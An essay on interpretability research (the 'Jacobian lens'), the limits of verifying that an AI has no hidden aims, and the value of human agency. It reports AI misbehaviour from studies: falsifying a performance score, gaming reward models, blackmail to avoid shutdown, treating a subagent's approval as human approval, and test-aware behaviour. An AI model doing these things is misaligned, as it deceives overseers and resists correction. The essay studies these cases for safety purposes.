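*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) introduces the Jacobian lens, a method for reading words that a model is disposed to say but may never write.

Let *h* be the model's internal state at some layer while it processes one piece of a text, and let *z* be its final state, from which it picks the next word. A small change in *h* alters *z* at that point in the text and at later ones. Gurnee and colleagues measured this effect in a thousand texts and averaged it:

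*J = average of ∂z/∂h*

The averaging separates what a state generally disposes the model to say from what it leads to in one particular text. To read a state, they multiply it by *J* and then apply *W*, the model's own table for converting final states into words:

*word probabilities = softmax(W · norm(Jh))*

Here "norm" rescales the numbers and "softmax" turns them into probabilities. The result is a ranked list of words.

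Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary of the research, describes an experiment in which researchers asked Claude how many legs the animal that spins webs has. "Spider" appeared in the list, although it was in neither the question nor the answer. When the researchers replaced the internal pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", Claude answered six instead of eight, so the pattern was part of the reasoning.

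The method has also revealed misconduct. In a test before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, the model was supposed to improve a system's performance score but instead edited the file that held the score. "Manipulation" appeared in the lens as the model typed the false figures. Gurnee and colleagues also examined the model from the auditing game. "Reward" and "bias" appeared among its top 25 words even when someone asked it to multiply 17 by 23. Neither word ever appeared there in a normal version of the model. An older version of the technique found neither word.

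Another experiment shows why the ministry couldn't rely on good behaviour. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played an email assistant that discovers that the executive about to shut it down is having an affair. It never attempted blackmail in 180 runs. But the lens showed "fake" and "fictional" early in the scenario, so the researchers suppressed those patterns and others associated with being tested. The model then attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs. In most of the others it still refused, reasoning that blackmail would be wrong.

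### Nanda's critique

Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, argued in 2025 that interpretability was unlikely to provide highly reliable safeguards against deception by superintelligent AI. He had once believed that it could. He objected that the usual argument for interpretability, that an AI can fake its behaviour much more easily than its thoughts, holds interpretability to a lower standard than behavioural testing. Superposition and errors in the tools prevent confident conclusions even about a model that isn't trying to hide anything.

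Nanda didn't think behavioural tests were reliable enough either. He suggested that "highly reliable" might mean a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe, and expected neither approach to reach that without a breakthrough, perhaps one made by AI researchers. He recommended combining imperfect methods that fail in different ways. For example, if behavioural tests miss 20% of dangerous systems and interpretability misses 30%, together they miss 6% when their failures are independent, but still 20% when interpretability misses everything the behavioural tests miss.

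Nanda returned to the subject in July 2026, when Anthropic invited him to comment on the Jacobian lens. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026), he calls the work fantastic and reports that his team reproduced its core findings on an open model. His team could not replicate some experiments, including those on poetry and arithmetic, though he thinks its own errors or the weaker model may explain this. He expects the lens to be moderately useful for auditing Google's models, mainly as a source of explanations that an auditor might not have considered.

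His view of the technique's reliability is much closer to what he wrote in 2025. He expects the lens to miss important things and raise many false alarms, and says basically no existing interpretability technique avoids this. He also has doubts about the blackmail experiment, because suppressing "fake" may only have stopped the model from writing that the scenario was a test, and what a model writes affects what it does next. However, he now expects that reading models' written reasoning will eventually stop working, because larger models can do more of their thinking without writing it down. This makes methods like the lens more valuable even if they remain unreliable.

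An invented example shows how much an auditor can learn from such a method. Suppose there is a 30% chance that a model secretly suspects it is being tested, and the telltale words appear in 60% of cases where it does and 20% of cases where it doesn't. If the words appear, the probability that the model suspects a test rises to 56%. If they don't, it falls only to about 18%, which is far too high to rule out suspicion.

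Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that some misaligned reasoning may never appear in the lens. The patterns the lens detects account for less than a tenth of the model's internal activity, and the model seems to use them mostly for deliberate reasoning. In one experiment, the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" inside a model that was reading a Spanish passage. The model then identified the language as French, but continued the passage in fluent Spanish when asked. Writing Spanish was so well practised that it didn't depend on the patterns the researchers had changed, and a sufficiently practised form of deception might not depend on them either.

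Showing that a method is reliable enough would also take a lot of testing. To be 95% sure that it catches at least 90% of dangerous systems, researchers would have to test it on 29 separate planted flaws without a miss. To show that it catches at least 99%, the rate for the better of the two tests in the earlier threshold model, they would need 299. Even a perfect record might overstate the method's reliability, because planted flaws may be easier to find than natural ones. Nanda notes that training a model to have a flaw can leave it thinking about the flaw's narrow subject all the time.

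### Safe for whom

Suppose researchers have solved all these problems, and the ministry is correct that the system has no hidden aims. The system still has open aims that somebody chose.

Anthropic judges its models against Claude's Constitution, a document it wrote to describe how it wants Claude to behave. A model could follow this document perfectly and still act on priorities that the public had no part in choosing. Anthropic publishes the Constitution but says it may also train models on unpublished guidelines that are consistent with it. An official who takes "aligned" to mean "aligned with the public" is assuming more than any inspector has claimed.

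Better interpretability could reveal whom a system serves. Inspectors might give the ministry's AI cases in which the interests of the minister, the supplier and a claimant conflict, and see whose interests influence its decision. They might also uncover a secret loyalty. But they couldn't determine from the model's internals whose interests should prevail.

Interpretability research may also make it easier for whoever controls a model to choose its aims. Gurnee and colleagues interrupted a model partway through thousands of tasks, asked it to reflect, and trained it to answer with principles from Anthropic's Constitution. The model became more honest in the tasks, although they never trained its behaviour there. Words such as "honest" and "integrity" now appeared in the lens, and most of the improvement vanished when the researchers suppressed the corresponding patterns. The procedure doesn't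 seem to require good principles, so a government could presumably use it to instil obedience to the ruling party.

### Settings that nobody inspected

A verdict can be correct for every setting inspectors examined and still not hold elsewhere. One of Anthropic's test models had learned to cheat on programming tasks, which led to other kinds of misconduct. Later safety training made it behave well in conversation, but not when it worked on code as an agent. On 40 ordinary coding requests, the lens showed words such as "fraud" and "secretly" as the model began its answers. On requests unrelated to coding, the lens showed no sign of the problem. An inspector who examined only conversations would have truthfully reported finding nothing, and a software company might have taken that report as permission to give the model access to the company's code.

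Better interpretability could close part of this gap. The lens detected the model that exploited reward models even when the question was about arithmetic, so some aims can leave traces even in unrelated tasks. For aims that don't, inspectors could examine more settings before release and keep monitoring the system in use. But continuous monitoring can produce many false alarms. If the ministry's system makes a million decisions a month and the monitor wrongly flags one in a thousand, officials have a thousand false alarms to investigate every month.

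It is harder to predict how a system will respond to something entirely new. The ministry's AI may never have encountered a banking collapse in which half the country's firms stop paying tax. There may be no plan for inspectors to find, because the system will form one only when the collapse happens. Inspectors would need to understand how the system extends its aims to unfamiliar situations, which takes much more than reading what it is thinking now. Nanda thinks it fairly implausible in general that anyone could be highly confident about a complex property of a complex system across unpredictable situations.

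### The next version

The ministry's verdict covers the system the researchers inspected, but suppliers often replace their models. Under its retired goal, Anthropic planned to assess any significantly more capable model before releasing it to the public. For a new internal model, a senior official could allow temporary use before the assessment was complete, and Anthropic said this would usually happen. If a company starts using a new model every month and each inspection takes six weeks, the company replaces each model before its inspection is over.

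Faster inspection would solve much of this problem. Nanda's team took about an hour on eight powerful chips to build a lens for an open model with 397 billion parameters. Interpreting what the lens showed would take longer, but AI could help with that. But future models may reason in strings of numbers instead of words, and Nanda isn't sure that techniques for translating a model's thoughts into language would still work.

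The problem is harder when an AI system designs its successor. Anthropic thinks it plausible that its systems could fully automate the work of large research teams, including AI research, as soon as early 2027. An honest system could still make a design mistake, and people who know it is trustworthy may inspect its work less carefully.

Developers already use AI to check AI. Casper and Mindermann (2026), in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, report that this increasingly includes safety evaluations, so people may struggle to understand and verify the oversight system itself. A correct verdict that the AI overseer is honest would help a great deal, because people could stop worrying that it was hiding problems in the model it inspected, but they would still need to know how often it missed them.

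### Honest systems working together

Even if inspectors correctly cleared every system a government used, the systems could still do harm together. Suppose a ministry's AI flags a builder for an audit because he paid his tax late. A bank's AI receives a record of the audit and reduces his credit. He then can't pay his suppliers, so they pay their own tax late, and the ministry's AI flags them too. Each system acts reasonably and pursues the aim its owner gave it, but the way the systems respond to each other causes harm.

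In experiments, Anthropic found that teams of AI agents working towards a common goal, which it calls AI organisations, produced more effective but less aligned solutions than single agents. A business could therefore have good reason to use a team, even though a verdict on its members wouldn't cover the team's behaviour. Casper and Mindermann describe the safety of systems with many agents as an area of ongoing research.

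Reading one system's internals can sometimes help. In another test of Opus 4.6, the model had a subordinate agent approve its action and then treated that approval as if it had come from a human. "Fake" and "fraud" appeared in the lens as the model wrote the message. But the builder's case involves no fraud for a lens to detect. To find that kind of problem, the ministry and the bank would have to test their systems together and share records. Inspecting single models also could not rule out larger versions of the problem, such as the gradual drift of whole institutions.

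### An honest chief executive with other priorities

An honest system may still be the wrong one to put in charge. Kokotajlo compares the decision to a charity board considering a candidate for chief executive who would never deceive the board or resist dismissal, but whose priorities may differ from the board's.

Suppose the charity runs 200 village clinics, and its new chief executive says openly that she believes medical research would save more lives. In her first year she proposes closing ten clinics to pay for a laboratory, and the board finds her figures convincing. She makes a similar case every year, and after twelve years the charity has closed 120 clinics and spends most of its money on research. The board would have rejected this change if she had proposed it all at the start. She never deceived anyone, and the board could have dismissed her at any time. The board was right to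 trust her, but it also let her judgement replace its own.

With an AI, the board might be able to learn more about such differences in advance. Gurnee and colleagues asked Sonnet 4.5 to choose between outcomes where there is no agreed right answer, such as better animal welfare or cheaper food. They then made it begin an answer with the option it had rejected. The word "BUT" immediately became prominent in the lens, yet in 88% of cases the model still argued for that option without voicing any objection. The ministry could use the same method to look for unstated differences between its AI's priorities and parliament's. For example, the AI might give more weight to revenue than parliament does, and less to sparing small traders from repeated audits.

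That would be very useful, because parliament could correct the AI or keep those decisions for itself. Interpretability could show what the AI would do with more power, but not whether it should have that power. If the AI and parliament disagree about small traders, even a perfect reading of the AI's priorities would not determine whose view should prevail.

### From a narrow finding to a broad licence

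A model can appear better aligned than earlier ones and still pose more risk. Anthropic wrote in its system card for Claude Mythos Preview that the model appeared to be its best-aligned so far. It also wrote that people used the model more autonomously than any earlier one, and that the model sometimes took concerning actions to get around obstacles. *The Safety Tests Are Breaking* notes that the same document rated the overall risk as very low but higher than for previous models.

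Both statements can be true. If a new model is half as likely as the old one to cause harm in a given task, but performs ten times as many tasks without supervision and can do twice as much damage in each, the expected harm is ten times as great. People may have given the model more freedom mainly because it was more capable, and the system card doesn't show that better alignment was the reason. But anyone who quoted only the first finding would give customers a reason to delegate more while omitting the figure that should make them hesitate.

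The ministry's verdict could mislead people in the same way. The inspectors report that version 3 of the audit system, which they examined on 4,000 past cases, has no hidden aims. The minister tells parliament that researchers have verified the system, and the supplier then advertises that the government uses verified AI. A year later the benefits office buys version 4, connects it to two other systems and lets it decide who must renew a claim. Everyone has told the truth, but the office is now relying on a new version, for a new task and alongside other systems, to make choices about how to treat poor people. The inspectors examined none of this, as the office could have learned by reading their report instead of relying on the advertisement.

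## How the value placed on human agency changes the verdict

Even if the benefits office had ordered every inspection it needed, and the inspectors had correctly cleared version 4 for its new task and connections, some people would still want human officials to decide who must renew a claim. They have different reasons, and a correct verdict on the system's aims largely answers only one of them, which is that people need control to fix mistakes.

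### Self-government for its own sake

Some people think a community should run its own affairs even if somebody else would run them better. Dahl and Nexø describe an idea of freedom in which people fulfil themselves by taking an active part in governing their community. This differs from freedom from interference, which a wise ruler can provide by leaving people alone.

Learning that the office's AI is honest hardly affects this reason, because it assures a voter that the decisions are safe without giving her more control over them. Parliament can still delegate a good deal without giving up self-government. Many countries let an independent central bank set interest rates, but the legislature gave the bank its goal and can change the law. This voter has more reason to worry about an AI that also chooses the goals, or about a delegation that parliament can no longer end.

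*Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (2025) considers objections to expert control that don't depend on how good the results are, focusing on coercion. An AI that restricts what people can do may be coercing them, but the main coercers are the people who decided how to align it, since they act on users through the AI. So a perfectly obedient AI that administers benefits extends the power of whoever wrote its instructions, and proving that it obeys gives claimants no say in what those instructions are.

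### A kind master

The philosopher Philip Pettit holds that people are unfree whenever someone else can interfere in their choices at will, even if that person never does. Pettit's *Domination and Subordination* (2026) gives the example of an employer who could fire a worker for speaking about politics but lets her say what she likes at election time. She speaks freely only because her employer permits it. His *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society* describes someone who finds every door open, but with a doorkeeper who could shut any of them and so is ultimately in charge. Pettit calls this kind of power domination, and defines freedom as not being subject to the will of another, "even a benevolent other".

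*Digital Domination* (2025), which applies this theory to AI, adds Pettit's view that people escape domination when they have "antipower", meaning power of their own over those who govern them. A ruler's kindness alone doesn't give them that power.

Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, argues that people would not be free under a superintelligent AI even if it were guaranteed never to harm them, because it could still harm them if it wanted to. It might ask people what they want and listen, but they couldn't overthrow it as citizens can overthrow a government. Sparrow expects people to try to please it, much as cats and dogs please their owners, and thinks a concern for freedom gives strong reason to halt research that might create such an AI.

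Sparrow's complaint is a serious problem for anyone who hopes that interpretability will make a handoff acceptable, because it concerns what the system could do, whereas a finding of no hidden aims shows what the system wants. He accepts that people would remain free if the AI's design made it impossible for it ever to want to act against their interests. Far better interpretability might one day establish something like that, but an estimated 0.055% chance of misalignment doesn't. Sparrow also doubts that anyone could impose such limits on a superintelligence, and fears that its fixed idea of people's interests would diverge from their own.

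Pettit's theory does give defenders of assurance one argument. He doesn't require complete protection from the powerful, since social norms or the prospect of ostracism may be enough to restrain them. His "eyeball test" asks whether people can look each other in the eye without good reason for fear or deference. If claimants know that inspectors have correctly cleared the AI, they have much less reason to fear it. But norms restrain a rich man because he suffers for breaking them, which gives his poorer neighbours some power over him. An inspection report removes most of the claimants' fear, but it gives them no such power over the AI, so they remain just as dependent on it.

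The objection depends on how much power the system has. An audit system that parliament can switch off next month dominates people much less than Sparrow's superintelligence would, if at all. The same system dominates people more as the ministry loses the staff who could replace it.

It may also matter who the master is. Niko Kolodny, to whom Pettit is replying, thinks the real wrong is that one person stands above another in a hierarchy, and that only natural persons can stand in that relation. If Kolodny is right, an AI can't make anyone its inferior, but a minister who commands the AI can. For Pettit, collective agents can also hold the kind of power that makes others unfree, and the weaker party needn't know about it. On his view, a claimant who learned years later that the office could have cut her off at will would have been unfree all along.

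Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, questions whether domination by a friendly AI would be so bad. He imagines a decadent future humanity that sets out to destroy or dominate every alien civilisation that might threaten it. An AI that can't act against humanity's interests would have to let this happen, while an AI with that power would prevent it. Luck prefers the second AI, and concludes that people should want the best amount of freedom rather than the most. He points out that parents dominate their children in Pettit's sense, and that anyone who hopes God exists is hoping for a dominator.

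Luck isn't confident that a friendly superintelligence would be the right kind of dominator. Accurate assurance would help, because it could reveal a good deal about which kind people were getting. However, his example is easy, since almost everyone would want someone to stop a galactic massacre. Few of the benefits office's decisions would get such wide agreement. Luck shows that domination can be worth accepting for the sake of something else, but he agrees that one must weigh its drawbacks against the good that interference does.

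### Participation and achievement

In *The Threat of Algocracy*, Danaher worries about government by algorithms that limit people's opportunities to take part in public decisions and to understand them. He adapts an argument from the philosopher David Estlund: if a decision's legitimacy depends on its results, and some people are better at finding the right results, those people should have the authority to decide. When Danaher substitutes algorithms for those people, the argument seems to favour letting algorithms decide.

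He avoids that conclusion by judging public decisions on both their results and their procedure. If only results mattered, a court could treat witnesses cruelly whenever this made its verdicts more accurate. He thinks procedure isn't enough either, because a court might respect everyone involved and still reach a clearly disastrous decision. On his view, a benefits system could get better results than officials do and still be less legitimate.

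In one of Danaher's examples, tax officials might ask an algorithm for audit targets, let it issue recommendations and even court summonses that they can decline to carry out, or leave everything to it. He warns that officials may keep the right to refuse and still be unable to second-guess a system whose reasoning is too complex for them. Interpretability could help if it explained the system's decisions in terms officials understood, but checking whether the system has hidden aims doesn't provide that explanation.

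*The root of algocratic illegitimacy* argues that Danaher puts too much weight on opacity. On its account, opaque government is illegitimate only because it leads to violations of the public's rights and of duties owed to the public, and algorithms don't seem to be subject to those duties in the relevant way. Even if that is true of the algorithm, the officials who installed it still owe a claimant reasons, and she can fairly complain to them if they have none to give.

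Danaher and Nyholm (2020) argue in *Automation, work and the achievement gap* that achievement is a key part of what makes work meaningful, and that AI opens gaps where people used to achieve things. An inspector who spends six months unravelling a fraud can be proud of her work, but she has no such achievement if an AI unravels it in a second and she signs the form. The AI's honesty doesn't make up for that loss, and may be why the ministry stopped giving her such cases.

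A tax inspector whose work is automated might achieve something elsewhere. People still work hard at chess long after computers surpassed them, and automation could free her for more demanding work. Achievement is therefore a good reason to care how people spend their days, but a weaker reason to keep them in charge of the tax system.

### Control as a way of correcting mistakes

Many people want control mainly because whoever makes decisions will sometimes get them wrong. Mateescu, in *Legitimate Delegation and the Preservation of Human Agency in Trustworthy Agentic AI*, argues that a system can be technically reliable and still weaken people's ability to supervise it. He proposes five conditions for legitimate delegation:

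- Users authorise the delegation and can withdraw it.
- The system's authority has clear limits, such as a cap on spending.
- Users can work out what it did and why.
- They can interrupt it, revise its actions or refuse them.
- They keep the practical skills that supervision requires.

The ministry's verdict doesn't establish any of these, though better interpretability could help with the third. Mateescu thinks people must be able to contest decisions because delegation never eliminates error. A system may follow its objective consistently and still do something its users reject once they consider the wider circumstances.

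Still, accurate assurance addresses much of this concern. Hidden hostility is the error that people would most need power to correct, and they would probably discover it too late. If human control prevents losses of 10 units a year, 6 from hidden hostility and 4 from other mistakes, a test that removes 99% of the losses from hidden hostility cuts the value of that control to about 4 units a year.

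The remaining mistakes could still become very serious. Kulveit and colleagues observe that even the worst institutions of the past relied on people, and so eventually collapsed if they failed to meet basic human needs. An automated state might not have that limit. Someone who values human control as a safeguard should therefore want less of it after a correct verdict, but still some. Someone who values self-government for its own sake, or who objects to depending on a kind master, has much less reason to change their mind because of the verdict.

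### If only results count

Someone who cares only about results, as Bentham's Bulldog is inclined to, doesn't value human control for its own sake. They still have to count the errors that people could no longer correct, but as worse results rather than a loss of freedom.

An impartial view may go further and count the interests of AI systems. A commenter in a forum discussion of the paper by Kulveit and colleagues compared humanity's loss of influence to the decline of the aristocracy. Aristocrats lost power because of the industrial revolution, but few people think this was bad. The economy grew, so individual aristocrats weren't necessarily worse off, and most other people gained. If AI systems can have interests that matter morally, people might similarly lose relative power while the world as a whole improved.

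Duvenaud saw the same history as a warning, since owning land hadn't secured the aristocrats' position. The two readings are compatible because he was considering what happened to the old elite, while the commenter was considering whether the change was good for everyone.

Another participant asked what people would have to trade once machines did almost everything better. The commenter replied that people would own property, as retirees do, and that the law already protects individuals who are far weaker than the rest of society combined. Critics doubted that the law could bind a superintelligence, any more than chimpanzees could have used it to keep humans out of their habitat. They also suspected that AI systems would manage capital better and end up owning all of it. If people and AI systems each started with half of all capital and reinvested all their returns, at 4% a year for people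 and 6% for AI systems, the human share would fall to 28% after fifty years and 13% after a hundred.

Human beings also differ from the aristocracy because they can't marry into the new elite if its members are machines. An aristocrat's daughter could marry a manufacturer, and her grandchildren could run the factory.

In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, Barnett says that favouring "human values" over "AI values" is largely arbitrary from an impartial point of view. He expects that even unaligned AI systems will probably be conscious and share human moral concepts, and he would give them some control of the future, as people do with their children. Commenting on *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI*, he complained that "disempowerment" can describe a world in which people receive less than 1% of income but have a high standard of living.

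These arguments apply better to independent AI systems than to the ministry's system, which carries out the minister's instructions. If that system has no interests of its own, handing it more decisions gives the minister more power without giving agency to anyone new. If it does have interests, making it obey may wrong it.

### A rule for the overall verdict

Luck compares the decision to develop superintelligent AI to boarding a plane. People accept a small risk of a crash because they expect to arrive safely. They wouldn't board if the best they could hope for was a hijacking that everyone survived after a few traumatic days. The decision therefore depends on both the chance of survival and the value of what follows.

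Let *S* be the chance of avoiding catastrophe and *V* the value of the future if people avoid it. The subscript 0 means without accurate assurance and 1 means with it. If a catastrophe leaves nothing of value, the expected value of the future is *SV*. Assurance is therefore bad on balance when *S₁V₁* is less than *S₀V₀*, which is the same as:

*V₁/V₀ < S₀/S₁*

In an invented example, assurance raises the chance of avoiding catastrophe from 0.85 to 0.95. *S₀/S₁* is then about 0.895, so assurance is worth having as long as the future keeps at least 89.5% of its value. Now split that value into human agency, *A*, and all other goods, *G*, such as health and wealth, and let *w* be the weight someone gives to agency:

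*V = wA + (1 − w)G*

Assurance leads to more delegation, so agency falls from 0.6 to 0.3 while other goods rise from 0.7 to 0.8. If *w* is the weight given to agency, *V₀* is *0.7 − 0.1w* without assurance and *V₁* is *0.8 − 0.5w* with it. Multiplying each value by its chance of survival shows that assurance has the higher expected value when *w* is below 0.165/0.39, or about 0.42. For someone who gives agency a weight of 0.2, assurance raises the expected value from 0.578 to 0.665, but for someone who gives it 0.6, assurance lowers the expected value from 0.544 to 0.475.

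Someone who gives agency a weight of 0.42 would give up about 0.07 of other goods to avoid losing 0.1 of agency. That isn't an extreme position, so on these figures reasonable people could disagree about whether accurate assurance is good.

They could also value agency equally and still disagree, because they estimate the danger differently. If the chance of survival without assurance is 0.5, assurance is the better choice at any weight on agency below 0.96, but if that chance is 0.94, the break-even weight drops to 0.27. Someone who thinks catastrophe is unlikely therefore has more reason to worry about the effect on human influence.

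The result also depends on the form of the calculation. When the two parts of *V* are added, enough wealth can make up for any loss of agency. Someone who thinks a rich future without human agency would be almost worthless could multiply the parts instead, using *V = AʷG¹⁻ʷ*, which lowers the break-even weight from 0.42 to 0.30. Treating catastrophe as worth nothing also favours assurance slightly. If people survived an AI takeover with no agency and other goods at 0.2, the break-even weight in the additive calculation would be 0.39.

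Counting AI systems' agency can reverse the result for people who value agency most. Suppose human agency makes up half of all the agency that matters, and delegation raises AI systems' own agency from 0 to 0.8. Total agency then rises from 0.3 to 0.55, and assurance gives the better result however much weight people place on agency. But this holds only if AI systems have morally significant agency and enough freedom to exercise it.

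Nobody should count the same benefit of human control twice. If someone values human control only for correcting mistakes, *w* is zero and uncorrected mistakes reduce *G*. With *w* at zero, assurance wins in the original example, but it would lose if those mistakes brought other goods below about 0.63. In that case, even a person who cares only about results could have good reason to oppose assurance.

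### If the loss is reversible, absolute or coming anyway

The table keeps the same chances of survival, 0.85 without assurance and 0.95 with it, and changes what happens to agency and other goods.

| Case | Agency without and with assurance | Other goods without and with assurance | Assurance wins when the weight on agency is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 0.6, 0.3 | 0.7, 0.8 | below 0.42 |
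| Loss lasts for half the future | 0.6, 0.45 | 0.7, 0.75 | below 0.59 |
| Loss lasts for a fifth of the future | 0.6, 0.54 | 0.7, 0.72 | anything |
| Absolute disempowerment | 0.6, 0.05 | 0.7, 0.2 | nothing |
| Half the change was coming anyway | 0.45, 0.3 | 0.75, 0.8 | below 0.56 |
| All of it was coming anyway | 0.3, 0.3 | 0.8, 0.8 | anything |

If people take decisions back, agency returns to 0.6 and other goods to 0.7, so the table gives averages over the whole future. If the loss lasts only a fifth of that time, assurance scores slightly higher even for someone who values only agency, by 0.513 to 0.51. The result therefore depends heavily on whether people keep the skills and legal powers they need to take decisions back, which the ministry's 500 practising auditors were meant to preserve. Kulveit and colleagues expect the loss to be effectively irreversible.

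If assurance leads to absolute disempowerment, people lose other goods as well as agency, so even someone who gives agency no weight should reject it. Kulveit and colleagues describe how this could happen in a rich economy. AI systems might compete with people for land, energy and raw materials, and push up prices until people couldn't afford necessities. For someone who gives agency no weight, assurance would be no better than doing without it if it created a 29% chance of absolute disempowerment where there had been none, and otherwise led to the outcome in the original example. For someone who gives agency a weight of 0.2, a 17% chance would be enough.

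The last two rows assume that competition would have caused some or all of the delegation even without assurance, so assurance takes away less of people's agency, or none. Bentham's Bulldog thinks that, whatever anyone does now, people probably won't make most important decisions in the distant future, because AI will be so much more capable. In the discussion of *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI*, Barnett likewise says it is more or less the default outcome, and an acceptable one, for humans to have a high standard of living but a tiny share of income.

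But even an inevitable handover can come too soon. Suppose it happens in year 10 with assurance and in year 30 without it. Over a thousand years, average agency is 0.303 with assurance and 0.309 without it, a difference too small to outweigh the gain in safety. Over a century, the averages are 0.33 and 0.39, and assurance is then the worse option for people who give agency a weight above about 0.84. People who care mainly about their own lifetimes, or about using the extra twenty years to secure legal protections, may reasonably care about the delay.

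### Survival as a precondition of agency

People have to be alive to govern themselves, so someone who values agency might conclude that survival comes first and that anything that makes catastrophe less likely must be good for agency in the end.

The first part is right, and the rule already includes it, because *S* multiplies the value of agency along with everything else. But survival doesn't guarantee agency, even though agency requires it. In the original example, someone who values only agency expects 0.51 of it without assurance and 0.285 with assurance. Assurance halves the agency of those who survive, so this person should accept it only if it at least doubles their chance of surviving, which is impossible when that chance is already 85%. If the chance were 40% and assurance raised it to 95%, even this person should welcome assurance.

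A stricter view would give survival absolute priority over agency. It would recommend accepting permanent rule by a benevolent AI to raise the chance of survival from 85% to 85.01%, and hardly anyone who values self-government would agree. Many people have risked death for their country's independence, though they were risking some lives and not the whole species. Their example therefore supports giving survival great weight but not absolute priority.

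Kulveit and colleagues think the loss of influence could also plausibly end in human extinction, since people need many resources to flourish and might lose the power to secure them. Anyone who gives survival priority has to count those deaths by lowering *S₁*. If assurance caused the loss of influence, and one in ten of the futures that escaped a takeover by misaligned AI ended in extinction this way, *S₁* would fall from 0.95 to 0.855. Nearly all the extra safety would be gone, and people would still have lost half their agency.
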